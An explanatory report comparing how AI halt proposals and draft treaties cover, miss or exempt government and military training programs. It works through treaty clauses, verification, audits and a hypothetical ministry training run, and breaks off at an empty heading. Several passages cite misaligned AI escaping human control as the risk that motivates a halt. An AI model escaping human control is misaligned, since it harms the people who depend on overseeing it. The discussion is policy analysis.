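# How AI halt and treaty proposals treat government and military programs

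## How a halt can cover, miss or exempt a government program

An AI halt proposal is a plan to stop training the most capable artificial intelligence systems, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Some are draft treaties between states, while others are bills for a national legislature or appeals to companies to pause voluntarily. The usual target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Some drafters would stop sooner, before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of such tasks and could then do much of the research leading to ASI.

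Nobody can reliably tell what a new model will be able to do before it exists, so drafters tend to limit the computation used to train it. A training run is the process that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but settled on computation as a proxy. Their paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, includes the text of a model treaty.

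A rule that names only companies would stop the firms that train the best-known models, but it might not stop an army. Whether a halt covers governments often depends on small differences in wording, such as whether a state makes promises about its own conduct or only about that of firms on its territory.

### What counts as a state program

A state program is AI development by a government body or armed force, or by a company working for one under contract. In the simplest case, staff at a government laboratory train a model on government machines. A company may instead do the work under a classified contract, with private engineers and perhaps private chips, while the government pays and decides who may see the result. A military data center can combine the two, with company engineers running the training in a building the armed forces control.

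The US military has published a good deal about its use of AI, mostly about its purchases. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions. The Pentagon's AI office, then called the CDAO, was also giving military commands access to commercial models through an Army workspace and other platforms. The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, built its GenAI.mil service on a government edition of Google's Gemini. The agreements in the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from May 2026, let eight companies deploy their AI on classified networks. By then, more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used GenAI.mil.

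In these dealings, the Defense Department is a customer. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that depending on one model had been a mistake, because the lead in the industry changes every month or even every week. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes commercial models from several vendors in use on classified and unclassified systems. Heavy use of these models does not amount to training. Fortune (2026) reported that the military edition of ChatGPT keeps its data inside the department's environment and does not use it to train models.

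The Pentagon may be moving toward training, though. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then the models could read such data but not learn from it. The department would keep ownership of the data and try the method on unclassified material first. The training would take place in a data center cleared for classified government projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

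According to a less certain report, the aggregator daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch story, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, confirmed that engineering work had begun on several large language models for government-owned environments. That could mean training new models or only installing existing ones on government machines. None of these accounts describes the Pentagon training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) from scratch, but Stanley's statement is reason enough not to claim that the Pentagon only buys models.

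Outsiders have limited information about the Pentagon's AI work. The Intercept had to sue for the contract records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the website of the Pentagon's AI office listed only two officials. The office had also become the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not reflect a technical milestone, and it is not evidence of a program to build ASI in the sense that halt proposals use.

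Only expert judgment is available on hidden programs. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but that this might change as governments grasped what ASI would mean for the balance of power. The purchases and plans described above all belong to one country's armed forces, so they don't show what the US Energy Department's laboratories, the Chinese military or other governments may be training.

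### Two promises in a treaty

A state that joins a treaty, known as a party, can make two promises about AI training. It can promise not to do the forbidden training itself (a duty to abstain), and it can promise to stop the people and companies under its authority from doing it (a duty to prevent). In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a single clause commits each party to both. The party agrees not to conduct training runs above the treaty's thresholds and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. The draft's article on banned research also includes both duties.

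A government can meet a duty to abstain by giving orders to its own ministries and armed forces, but it usually needs a law to meet a duty to prevent others from doing what a treaty bans. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote regulations so that American companies, and not only the government, would comply.

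If a treaty left out the duty to abstain, a state could require a license for every private laboratory on its soil, refuse all the licenses, and continue the work in a defence ministry laboratory. It could argue that it had stopped everyone it promised to stop. Others could reply that a ministry is also an "entity" within the state's jurisdiction. That may be right, but a treaty on which the major powers stake their security should not depend on how one word is read. Without the duty to prevent, a state could refrain from training a model itself while a friendly company trained one and sold the result to the government.

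If a treaty requires a state both to abstain from halted AI work and to prevent others from doing it, the state is in breach when a military contractor does that work, whether or not the contractor counts as part of the state. The promise to abstain can also apply to a government's work abroad, such as in a rented data center in a country outside the treaty, where a duty limited to the state's own jurisdiction might not.

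A national law applies only to those its wording covers, and terms such as "company", "developer" or "person" may or may not include the government that enacted it. A voluntary pledge covers only its signatories, and may not bind even them.

### Who builds the system, and what it is for

Some rules depend on who develops a system (actor rules) and others on what the system is for (purpose rules). Suppose a defence ministry builds a model to run its payroll, while a private firm, at its own expense, builds one to choose artillery targets. A law that exempts government bodies would exempt the payroll model but cover the targeting model, and a law that exempts military purposes would probably do the reverse.

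The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, has used both kinds of rule in its convention on AI. Article 3 of its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (March 2024) first sets rules by type of actor, and these are stricter for governments than for businesses. States must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, states may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures".

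The article then removes much of this coverage, depending on an activity's purpose. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that they respect international law and democratic institutions. The text excludes matters of national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Commission (2025) describes the same exclusions in the finished convention. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the official explanatory report makes clear that the national security exemption applies to any type of entity doing the work, including contractors as well as ministries.

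The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has a similar rule. Its Article 2(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity. Under the Act's *Recital 24*, the entity may be public or private. Because of the word "exclusively", a system on sale to both armies and the public does not qualify. But the Act also exempts research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market, as the European Commission explains, and a model that a ministry trains and never releases may not reach the market at all.

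So exemption is normal in existing AI law, but it may not be a strong precedent for a halt, because neither exemption rests on a finding that military AI is safer. Recital 24 cites Article 4(2) of the EU's founding treaty, which reserves national security to the member states, and the role of public international law in defence policy. The convention leaves out defence in line with the Council of Europe's Statute. These reasons concern which institution may regulate armies, and they would not apply to a new treaty among states.

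Article 16 of the convention's draft requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because defence is out of scope, a state can complete that assessment without considering its armed forces. As of October 2026 the convention was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The treaty register in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026.

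Rules based on purpose are also hard to apply to training, because a general-purpose model may have no settled purpose while its developer is training it. The Pentagon's ChatGPT is a tailored version of a commercial product, and both can come from a single training run. If a halt exempted military purposes, a company with a defence customer could call almost any large training run military. National security, which the AI Act exempts, is also hard to separate from public security, according to an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog.

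Arms control offers the opposite precedent, because its treaties limit armed forces themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned most American and Soviet nuclear missiles in the range it covered. Drafters who see ASI mainly as a weapon or a catastrophe will look to those treaties, while those who start from consumer protection or human rights law will use a template that already exempts defence.

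### Reasons for including states and for exempting them

The main reason for including states in a halt is that the danger does not depend on who builds the system. Scher and colleagues worry most about misalignment, the failure of an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended, and they argue that anyone who builds ASI anywhere threatens everyone. If they are right, a military's misaligned model is no safer than a company's. Whether to include states is a harder choice for people who fear misuse more than misalignment, because they might trust a disciplined government laboratory over a careless startup but might equally fear what a government would do with an ASI that obeys it. Scher and colleagues also raise this risk when they write about unrivalled economic and military power in a few hands.

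AI work could also move from companies to an exempt government program. A halt on companies alone would leave thousands of skilled researchers without their usual work and very large numbers of chips without their most demanding use. An exempt ministry could hire the researchers and rent the chips, or perhaps seize the chips. Scher and colleagues note that the US government may seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation, and they mention this as a way to bring chips under supervision. A government could use the same power to take chips for its own AI training.

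Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A military exemption would make that suspicion almost impossible to dispel, because a large closed computing site would no longer be a sign of cheating.

The first argument for exempting states is secrecy. A foreign inspector who can tell what a military data center is computing may also learn other things there, and Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for exempting activities that others cannot check. It did not prohibit underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

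Deterrence is a second ground for exempting a government program. A government that suspects a hidden project abroad may want a program of its own, so that a rival gains nothing by cheating. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves. But the same paper's reasons for a halt include AI capabilities that undermine nuclear deterrence and so reward whoever strikes first. The case for an exemption depends largely on whether an army needs to train new frontier models or can manage with existing ones, which a halt on training would usually leave in service.

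The last argument for an exemption is that it might win over states that would reject a full ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states with large economic and military resources will join only if the treaty suits their security interests. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how strongly a military may resist limits. The company wanted contract terms to keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused, holding that it must be free to use software for "all lawful purposes", and later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A treaty would differ in that rivals would accept the same limits, and governments have often agreed to limits on those terms. Still, a department that fought over two restrictions on use will not easily give up training AI models.

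Secrecy seems the weakest of these arguments for exemption. It concerns how inspectors should work at a military site rather than whether the ban applies there. A treaty can forbid a training run and still keep foreign inspectors out of the server hall by relying on power measurements or automatic monitoring. The arguments about deterrence and the need to win states' agreement are harder to answer by changing the inspection method. They also partly motivate a different kind of exception, in which states stop their own programs and a single international project continues.

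### Four classes of treatment

The wording of a proposal can treat state programs in four ways. The sample clauses here are inventions.

- Express coverage: the text names government or military development and applies its limits to it. "No company, public agency or armed force may train a model above the threshold."
- General coverage: the text binds states themselves, or everyone, without naming the military. "Each party shall refrain from training above the threshold", or "No one may train above the threshold."
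- Silence: the text addresses companies, or nobody in particular, and leaves open whether governments must obey. "AI developers should stop training larger models."
- Sanctioned exception: a named state or international body may do what the text forbids to all others. "Only the joint laboratory may train above the threshold."

Express coverage leaves the least room for dispute. General coverage may forbid just as much, but a defence ministry that wants to continue can more easily argue that such an important restriction should have been stated explicitly. If the text is silent, the outcome can depend on things outside it, such as how a country's courts read statutes that do not mention the government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of a sanctioned exception, since it recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and requires the other parties to forgo such weapons.

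The European exclusions are broader than a sanctioned exception for one permitted builder, because they exempt a whole field of activity for any builder. A halt that copied them would let every army in the world keep building AI.

### A test case

The proposals are easier to compare using a hypothetical training run, in which a defence ministry trains a general-purpose model with 10^26 FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

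The length of the run follows from figures in Scher and colleagues. They calculate that such a cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in their own draft, in about 10,000 seconds. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast and imprecise, and chips working at half of their theoretical speed. The cluster then performs

10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^4 seconds = 10^20 FLOP per second,

or about 10^15 per chip. The ministry's run is a hundred times larger, so it takes

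10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 10^6 seconds,

which is about 11.6 days. It passes 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. For scale, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth as much. With a tenth of the chips the ministry would need nearly four months.

A site of this size would be difficult to hide. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before any cooling, and Scher and colleagues think satellites and power records would reveal far smaller clusters. The test is therefore mostly about whether the rule permits the ministry's data center, assuming foreign governments know that it exists and roughly what is going on inside.

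Two variants of this case each change one fact. In the contractor variant, a private company carries out the run for the ministry under a classified contract. The Pentagon's reported plan is similar, but it concerns military versions of existing models and probably involves far less computation. A rule that applies to companies would cover the contractor even where it would miss the ministry, unless working for the ministry also exempts the contractor. A rule based on the purpose of the run would treat the contractor and the ministry alike.

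In the narrow variant, the ministry uses the same amount of computation, but the model serves a single military task, such as finding submarines in sonar recordings. A plain compute threshold still forbids the run, because it applies regardless of the model's purpose. A ban on ASI or on general-purpose systems might not cover this model, and an exemption for exclusively military purposes would fit it better than the general-purpose model. Someone would also have to confirm that the model is as narrow as the ministry claims, which could require examining classified training data.

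## Two draft treaties that name military development

Two published proposals for a halt explicitly cover military programs. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, a complete draft from 2023, would bar armies and companies from training, owning or using AI systems above a fixed size. The conditional AI safety treaty, an outline from 2025, would let large training runs continue unless government auditors judged a model too dangerous.

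### The ban in Article II

Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, drafted the 2023 treaty. Its fourteen articles appear in their paper *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), whose current version dates from September 2025.

The main ban is in Article II, where each party "undertakes to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Another paragraph prohibits AGI, ASI and other "highly dangerous" AI, also for civilian or military purposes. That ban has no compute threshold, so it would still cover an AGI built with less than 10^24 FLOP. Systems between a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold are regulated. Any entity that develops or uses one must show that it follows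 suitable safeguards, such as information security rules, risk assessments or outside audits.

No article exempts defence or national security. "Military development" could mean development by an army or for one, but the ambiguity does no harm because the treaty also bans civilian development. An energy ministry's laboratory or a civilian intelligence agency therefore gets no better treatment than an army. The ban's coverage is express, but the paragraph on the regulated band is less explicit, since it omits "civilian or military" and uses only "any entity". A ministry is presumably an entity, but it would be showing its safeguards to its own government.

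The wording of the main ban may leave a loophole. Article II obliges each state to prohibit the banned activity, and so to prevent it, but does not add that the state itself will abstain. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, the parties undertook "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear tests in the places it covered. A government might argue that it had complied with the AI treaty by passing a law against large training runs, even if the law let the defence minister grant exceptions.

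The argument is weak. Armed forces do much of the world's military development, so a promise to prohibit it would mean little if they were exempt. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar reading of the Genocide Convention, holding that a state that undertakes to prevent genocide must also not commit it. The summary in Miotti and Wasil's paper also describes the states as agreeing not to develop such systems. Still, adding four words to Article II would have ruled out the argument.

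Defence ministries may find the ban on possession and use much harder to accept than the ban on training, because it would take away tools their staff already use, whereas a halt on training alone would only deny them a future capability. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by the standards of 2026. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, is about four times over it, and the treaty has no clause that protects models already in service. The Pentagon would have to withdraw any model above the limit from its networks, including any of the military-tuned frontier models whose early deployment US officials described to Vincent in September 2026.

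Article I defines FLOP as single-precision (32-bit) operations, but developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the definition would exclude those operations, so a huge 8-bit training run would count as close to zero FLOP. The parties would surely want a conversion rule, but the draft doesn't include one.

### Reports, inspections and exit

Under Article V, states report the amount and location of their own "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities", with no exemption for military data centers. But the treaty does not specify how many chips count as a large concentration, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *international treaty for global compute caps*, the online post that presented the draft. A government could therefore hide a cluster by setting its own threshold just above that cluster's size.

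Under the same article, the reporting system must let others verify declared sites and detect secret ones. States recognize the need for a protocol on investigations by independent evaluators inside their borders, and they undertake to negotiate it in good faith. Until they finish, no foreigner has a right to enter any data center, military or civilian. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left inspections to separate agreements, but it required talks to open within 180 days of its entry into force and the agreements to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. Miotti and Wasil set no deadline, so a party could keep a military site closed for years while negotiating in apparent good faith.

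States must also report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China can both veto Council action, so it could do little about a program run by either country's military. The clause refers to suspicion against "an individual or group", which suggests that the drafters had private developers in mind. States settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means that they agree on, and neither side can take the other to court.

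Article VIII is the one place where the treaty plainly requires less of military developers than of civilian ones. It requires civilian AI developers to share evidence of dangerous development, insights into dangerous capabilities and any suspicion of non-compliance, but places no matching duty on military laboratories. States must report these things themselves, so the information could still come out if the laboratory told its government and the government chose to tell others. The whistleblower clause partly makes up for this gap. It protects "any individual" who reports unlawful or dangerous development to the state or to a trusted international agency, including an army engineer. However, the treaty requires only "appropriate" protections, so it is unclear whether they would override national secrecy laws.

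The treaty needs only two ratifications and enters into force 60 days after the second. The United States and China could therefore start with an agreement between themselves, but two countries with no large data centers could also bring the ban into force before any country with a significant army had joined.

The draft has no article on reservations, the statements by which a joining state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. Under the general law of treaties, a state may attach a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or it conflicts with the treaty's purpose. A government could therefore try to ratify the treaty while exempting its armed forces. Other governments could respond that the words "civilian or military" make covering armed forces part of the treaty's purpose. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoids this dispute by ruling out all reservations.

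Miotti and Wasil's draft lets a party leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, language taken almost word for word from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It doubles that treaty's notice period from three months to six. Six months is not much of an obstacle for a military program, because the draft limits AI systems but not the number of chips. A state could lawfully own an idle cluster of 100,000 chips, give notice, prepare its data during the wait and start training the day its withdrawal takes effect. The notice period does give other governments a warning and time to respond before the run begins.

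### Article VI and the agency that could lift the ban

The parties also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, whose primary job under Article VI would be to verify that states comply. It would also research "highly powerful" AI systems to learn how to control them, and it would adjust the two thresholds. The Moratorium Threshold may be removed entirely if the agency obtains compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and ASI.

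That condition depends on the agency's ability to build systems that no one else may build, which seems to imply an exception, but no clause lets the agency cross the threshold. Any member state that hosted the agency's computers would have promised to prohibit all development above 10^24 FLOP on its territory. As the draft is now worded, the agency could study large systems only in theory or through smaller models.

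Research of that sort seems unlikely ever to yield compelling evidence about ASI. An agency that took its mandate seriously would probably ask for permission to train bigger models, and states could most naturally grant it in the later agreement that founds the agency. The drafters had such a body in mind. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), the companion policy paper, would let one international consortium exceed the threshold and presents the treaty as a step toward an international organization. Article VI supplies a reason for an exception and a body to receive it, but states would have to agree on the exception separately. One reader of the draft argued that they never should, because an uncontrollable AI is as dangerous in the hands of an international body as in those of the US military.

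If the agency lifted the Moratorium Threshold, it would free armies and companies as well as itself, because Article II sets a single threshold for everyone. All of them would then be subject only to the safeguards of the regulated band. But the separate ban on AGI and ASI would remain, because Article VI does not mention it. Every member state would still have to prohibit ASI, even if the agency had shown that it could build one safely. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. A government could cite the lifted threshold as permission for a military program, while its rivals cited the remaining ban.

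### The ministry's run under the ban

The defence ministry's run enters the regulated band after ten seconds and crosses the moratorium threshold within three hours. Article IV requires each state to develop and test emergency plans for stopping a run before or just after it crosses that threshold. The officials in charge of the plan would therefore need the authority to shut down a military data center within hours.

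The ministry's best defence is the definition of FLOP, because the imagined run uses 8-bit arithmetic. But the run would still be illegal under almost any sensible conversion. If four 8-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, the total would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the ceiling.

In the contractor variant, the case against the state is, if anything, simpler. A duty to prevent directly covers a private company on the state's territory, so the question of whether "prohibit" includes "abstain" does not come up. Delivering the finished model to the ministry would be a forbidden transfer, and the ministry would break the ban on possession by keeping it. It is less certain whether the company would count as a "civilian" developer with a duty to report what it had found, since it is a civilian firm working on a military program.

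The ministry would also have to stop work on the narrow sonar model, even if it could show that the model is nowhere near an AGI, because the treaty's definition of artificial intelligence includes machine learning for a single task. Miotti and Wasil admit in the text that compute is an imperfect proxy, and they require the parties to review the moratorium at least once a year in Geneva, but they offer no waiver for a large system that is demonstrably narrow.

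### A pause that depends on an audit

The conditional AI safety treaty starts from a different idea, that most large models may be safe enough to finish, so a halt should wait for evidence that one is not. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, proposed it in late 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set it out in more detail in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Most of their paper reviews other people's plans, and it ends with a short list of recommended provisions rather than treaty articles.

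The scheme relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. The institutes would choose a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it over time. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a figure, but the international proposals they reviewed set thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

Above the threshold, a developer would have to accept audits of the model during training, at intervals that the institutes approve. Institutes or other public bodies would carry out at least some of these audits with partial or full access to the model's inner workings, such as its parameters. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. The institutes might also demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and shows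 that the risk stays below a set level.

The paper's abstract describes a network of institutes with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Under the provisions, however, the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the states must then make sure that its development stops. States also bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. This may make no practical difference for a company, since its government can order it to stop. For a military model, the government would have to stop its own program on the advice of one of its own agencies or a foreign one. The provisions do not specify whose determination counts if the American and Chinese institutes disagree.

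The provisions also leave the burden of proof unclear. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the next triggers a pause only if they determine that it does. An institute without enough access to a model may be unable to reach either conclusion. In that case, the developer should stop under the first sentence but may continue under the second. This difference would matter most for secret military work, because a ministry could avoid a pause by withholding evidence.

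Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are weak. Nobody yet knows how to make evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and the UK institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A pause that depends on an audit can be no more reliable than the audit. Miotti and Wasil's fixed ceiling avoids this problem, but would also stop many models that might have done no harm.

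### What "ideally" concedes

Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty "would ideally apply" to models from the private and public sectors, for civilian or military use. They also decline to exempt an international research institute, so the treaty has no sanctioned exceptions.

The word "ideally" weakens this somewhat. According to the next sentence, the parties "would need to include" the United States and China for the treaty to be effective. The paper thus treats the two countries' membership as necessary but coverage of their militaries as only preferable. If either government offered to join on condition that its military was exempt, a negotiator following the paper would have more reason to accept than to refuse. None of the later provisions mentions the military, so the parties could drop military coverage without changing anything else in the scheme.

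The paper does not explain the choice of word. A likely reason is that it is about what states might realistically agree to, and it reviews at least one plan, by Trager and others, whose title limits it to civilian AI. The concession still leaves a significant gap, because the risks the authors want to reduce include humans losing control of an AI, whoever built it. The proposal belongs under express coverage because it names military models and would apply its limits to them, but the authors state this only as a hope, whereas Miotti and Wasil made it an obligation.

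### Could the institutes audit classified work?

An institute can audit a secret model only if its staff have security clearances and access to the right buildings. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that public auditors with suitable clearances handle the most sensitive evaluations. They add that an institute may be able to run these evaluations only on models from its own jurisdiction, so institutes would need to recognize each other's results.

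The United States has much of the practical capacity. Its institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with AI developers that support testing in classified environments. NIST (2026) notes that developers often hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A task force on national security risks brings in experts from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, and NIST counted more than ten participating agencies in May.

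However, these arrangements are set up for the government to examine companies' models, and the military is one of the examiners. To audit a Pentagon model, a center within the Commerce Department would have to judge a far more powerful department, some of whose experts take part in the center's own evaluations. Nothing in these arrangements gives the center the power to stop a military program.

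More recent American policy has moved the testing closer to the armed forces. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing program. The White House finalized the program's framework that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the same bodies audited a military model for a treaty, other countries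 would have to accept the result without knowing what the test was.

International arrangements are even weaker. The institutes have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026), the UK institute's report on a meeting in Seoul, lists members from nine countries and the European Union, but not China. Scholefield and colleagues found that China had no official national institute in early 2025, although five Chinese organizations did similar work between them. The network agrees on good testing practice and has no power to pause anything. In February 2026, the American institute described its role in the network partly as advocating "for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a government agency, but it would not reassure a rival who had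 to take the institute's word about a military model.

An institute could probably audit its own country's classified work if the government let it in, but it is much harder to see how the results could satisfy anyone abroad. Sharing the evidence would be risky, because a list of what a military model can and cannot do is useful to an enemy. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Its inspectors could confirm that a data center exists and perhaps that a training run has stopped, which is easier than confirming that a model is safe to continue. Of the two treaties, the ban would therefore be easier for foreign inspectors to verify, although its drafters left the inspections for later.

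### The ministry's run under the conditional treaty

The ministry's run, at 10^26 FLOP, exceeds every threshold for international agreements in the paper's review, so the institutes would almost certainly have set a lower one. If the treaty covers armies, which the paper calls the "ideal", the ministry must let auditors in but need not stop the run. The run takes less than twelve days and adds about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP each day, roughly twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Auditors would have to agree on their schedule and get their clearances before it started, then test the unfinished model every day or two. If they found nothing alarming, the ministry could lawfully complete a model that Miotti and Wasil's treaty would ban outright. If the parties had left armies out of the treaty, the ministry could complete the model without any audit.

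A contractor would face the same model audits. Accredited private firms would also check its security and management, and their staff would need clearances too. A contractor that rents machines would be easier to detect than a ministry with its own data center, because the proposal has cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. If negotiators left out military use, the treaty would cover neither the contractor nor the ministry.

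The sonar model would pass most easily. It might still need an audit, since the threshold is based on compute, but a system that only finds submarines poses little risk of escaping human control. But the institutes must also rule out unacceptable risk from "malicious use". Scholefield and colleagues give cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons as examples, but they do not say whether a government's own military operations can count as malicious. The navy that ordered the model would call its use defence, and the navy whose submarines it finds might disagree.

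## An international consortium as the only permitted developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Unlike the agency in the compute cap treaty, the consortium could train models above the threshold.

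The proposal for a monopoly stems from distrust of tests done after training. A model can gain dangerous abilities during training, so the proposal calls for constant oversight of every large run and the means to abort it. According to the proposal, this requires one central facility. Scholefield and colleagues also want checks during training, but they would send auditors to many developers instead.

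### How the consortium would work

Under the paper's proposal, the consortium would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported. Exclusivity means that only the consortium could train models above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity, to block larger training runs on their territory, and would verify each other's enforcement. The consortium would lower the threshold over time because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

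The consortium's focus on safety is the reason for its exclusivity. It would start with models about as capable as the largest of 2023 and try to rebuild them in forms that researchers can understand and keep within known bounds. It would move to more capable models slowly, only after proving the existing ones safe, and would pause if it could not. The proposal acknowledges that safer designs may be weaker than ordinary ones and would lose to them in open competition, so the moratorium would protect the consortium from faster projects.

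For security, the facility's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for leaks. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left, which in theory would stop an army from hiring them. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. It is a poor example for a consortium of rivals, because Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed an American design.

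Collective support for the consortium would depend on a treaty, which the United States and China might champion. Membership would be open to all, and members would share the benefits. The paper suggests a neutral site such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, and it lists criteria for choosing researchers. It doesn't include voting rules or say who would appoint the consortium's leaders or settle disputes between members.

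Wide membership also makes secrets harder to keep, so the proposal calls for broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Many armed forces would give up large training runs without learning much about the consortium's work. Their governments would have to trust that the few states involved in the research were not learning anything of military value.

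States that stayed out, or joined and cheated, would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. These controls would limit what a state could build in the future but would not take away the chips it already had.

### What the paper leaves open about armies

The October 2023 text does not mention member states' military programs or discuss possible exceptions for defence or national security. The word "military" appears only in remarks on the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

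The ban would make any advanced AI development outside MAGIC illegal, and no clause exempts government ministries. On an ordinary reading, a member state that trained a large model in an army laboratory would be breaking the ban.

The means of enforcement are much narrower. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that members would need no new monitoring at home, because almost all AI companies use cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs. An army with its own data center has no provider to block or report it. A footnote compares the members' mutual checks to nuclear-style inspections, which may require physical access to data centers. That would close the gap if it included military sites, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say whether it would.

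Members would share what the consortium produced. The paper predicts that narrow scientific tools would come first, such as successors to the protein-structure model AlphaFold, with a safety check before each release. General-purpose systems might come later, and the paper discusses the possibility that member states would deploy them. The proposal does not bar military use. Its safety tests concern whether people can control a system, and armed forces would want that at least as much as civilian users would. A member could end its own military program, wait for the consortium's general-purpose model and give it to its armed forces.

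The paper does not address whether its plan is politically feasible or what laws a ban would need. It suggests only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums, which might grow into a treaty. That limit is reasonable for six pages of text, but the national laws would determine whether a moratorium applied to a country's own army, which is the question defence ministries would care about most.

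### The consortium as regulator

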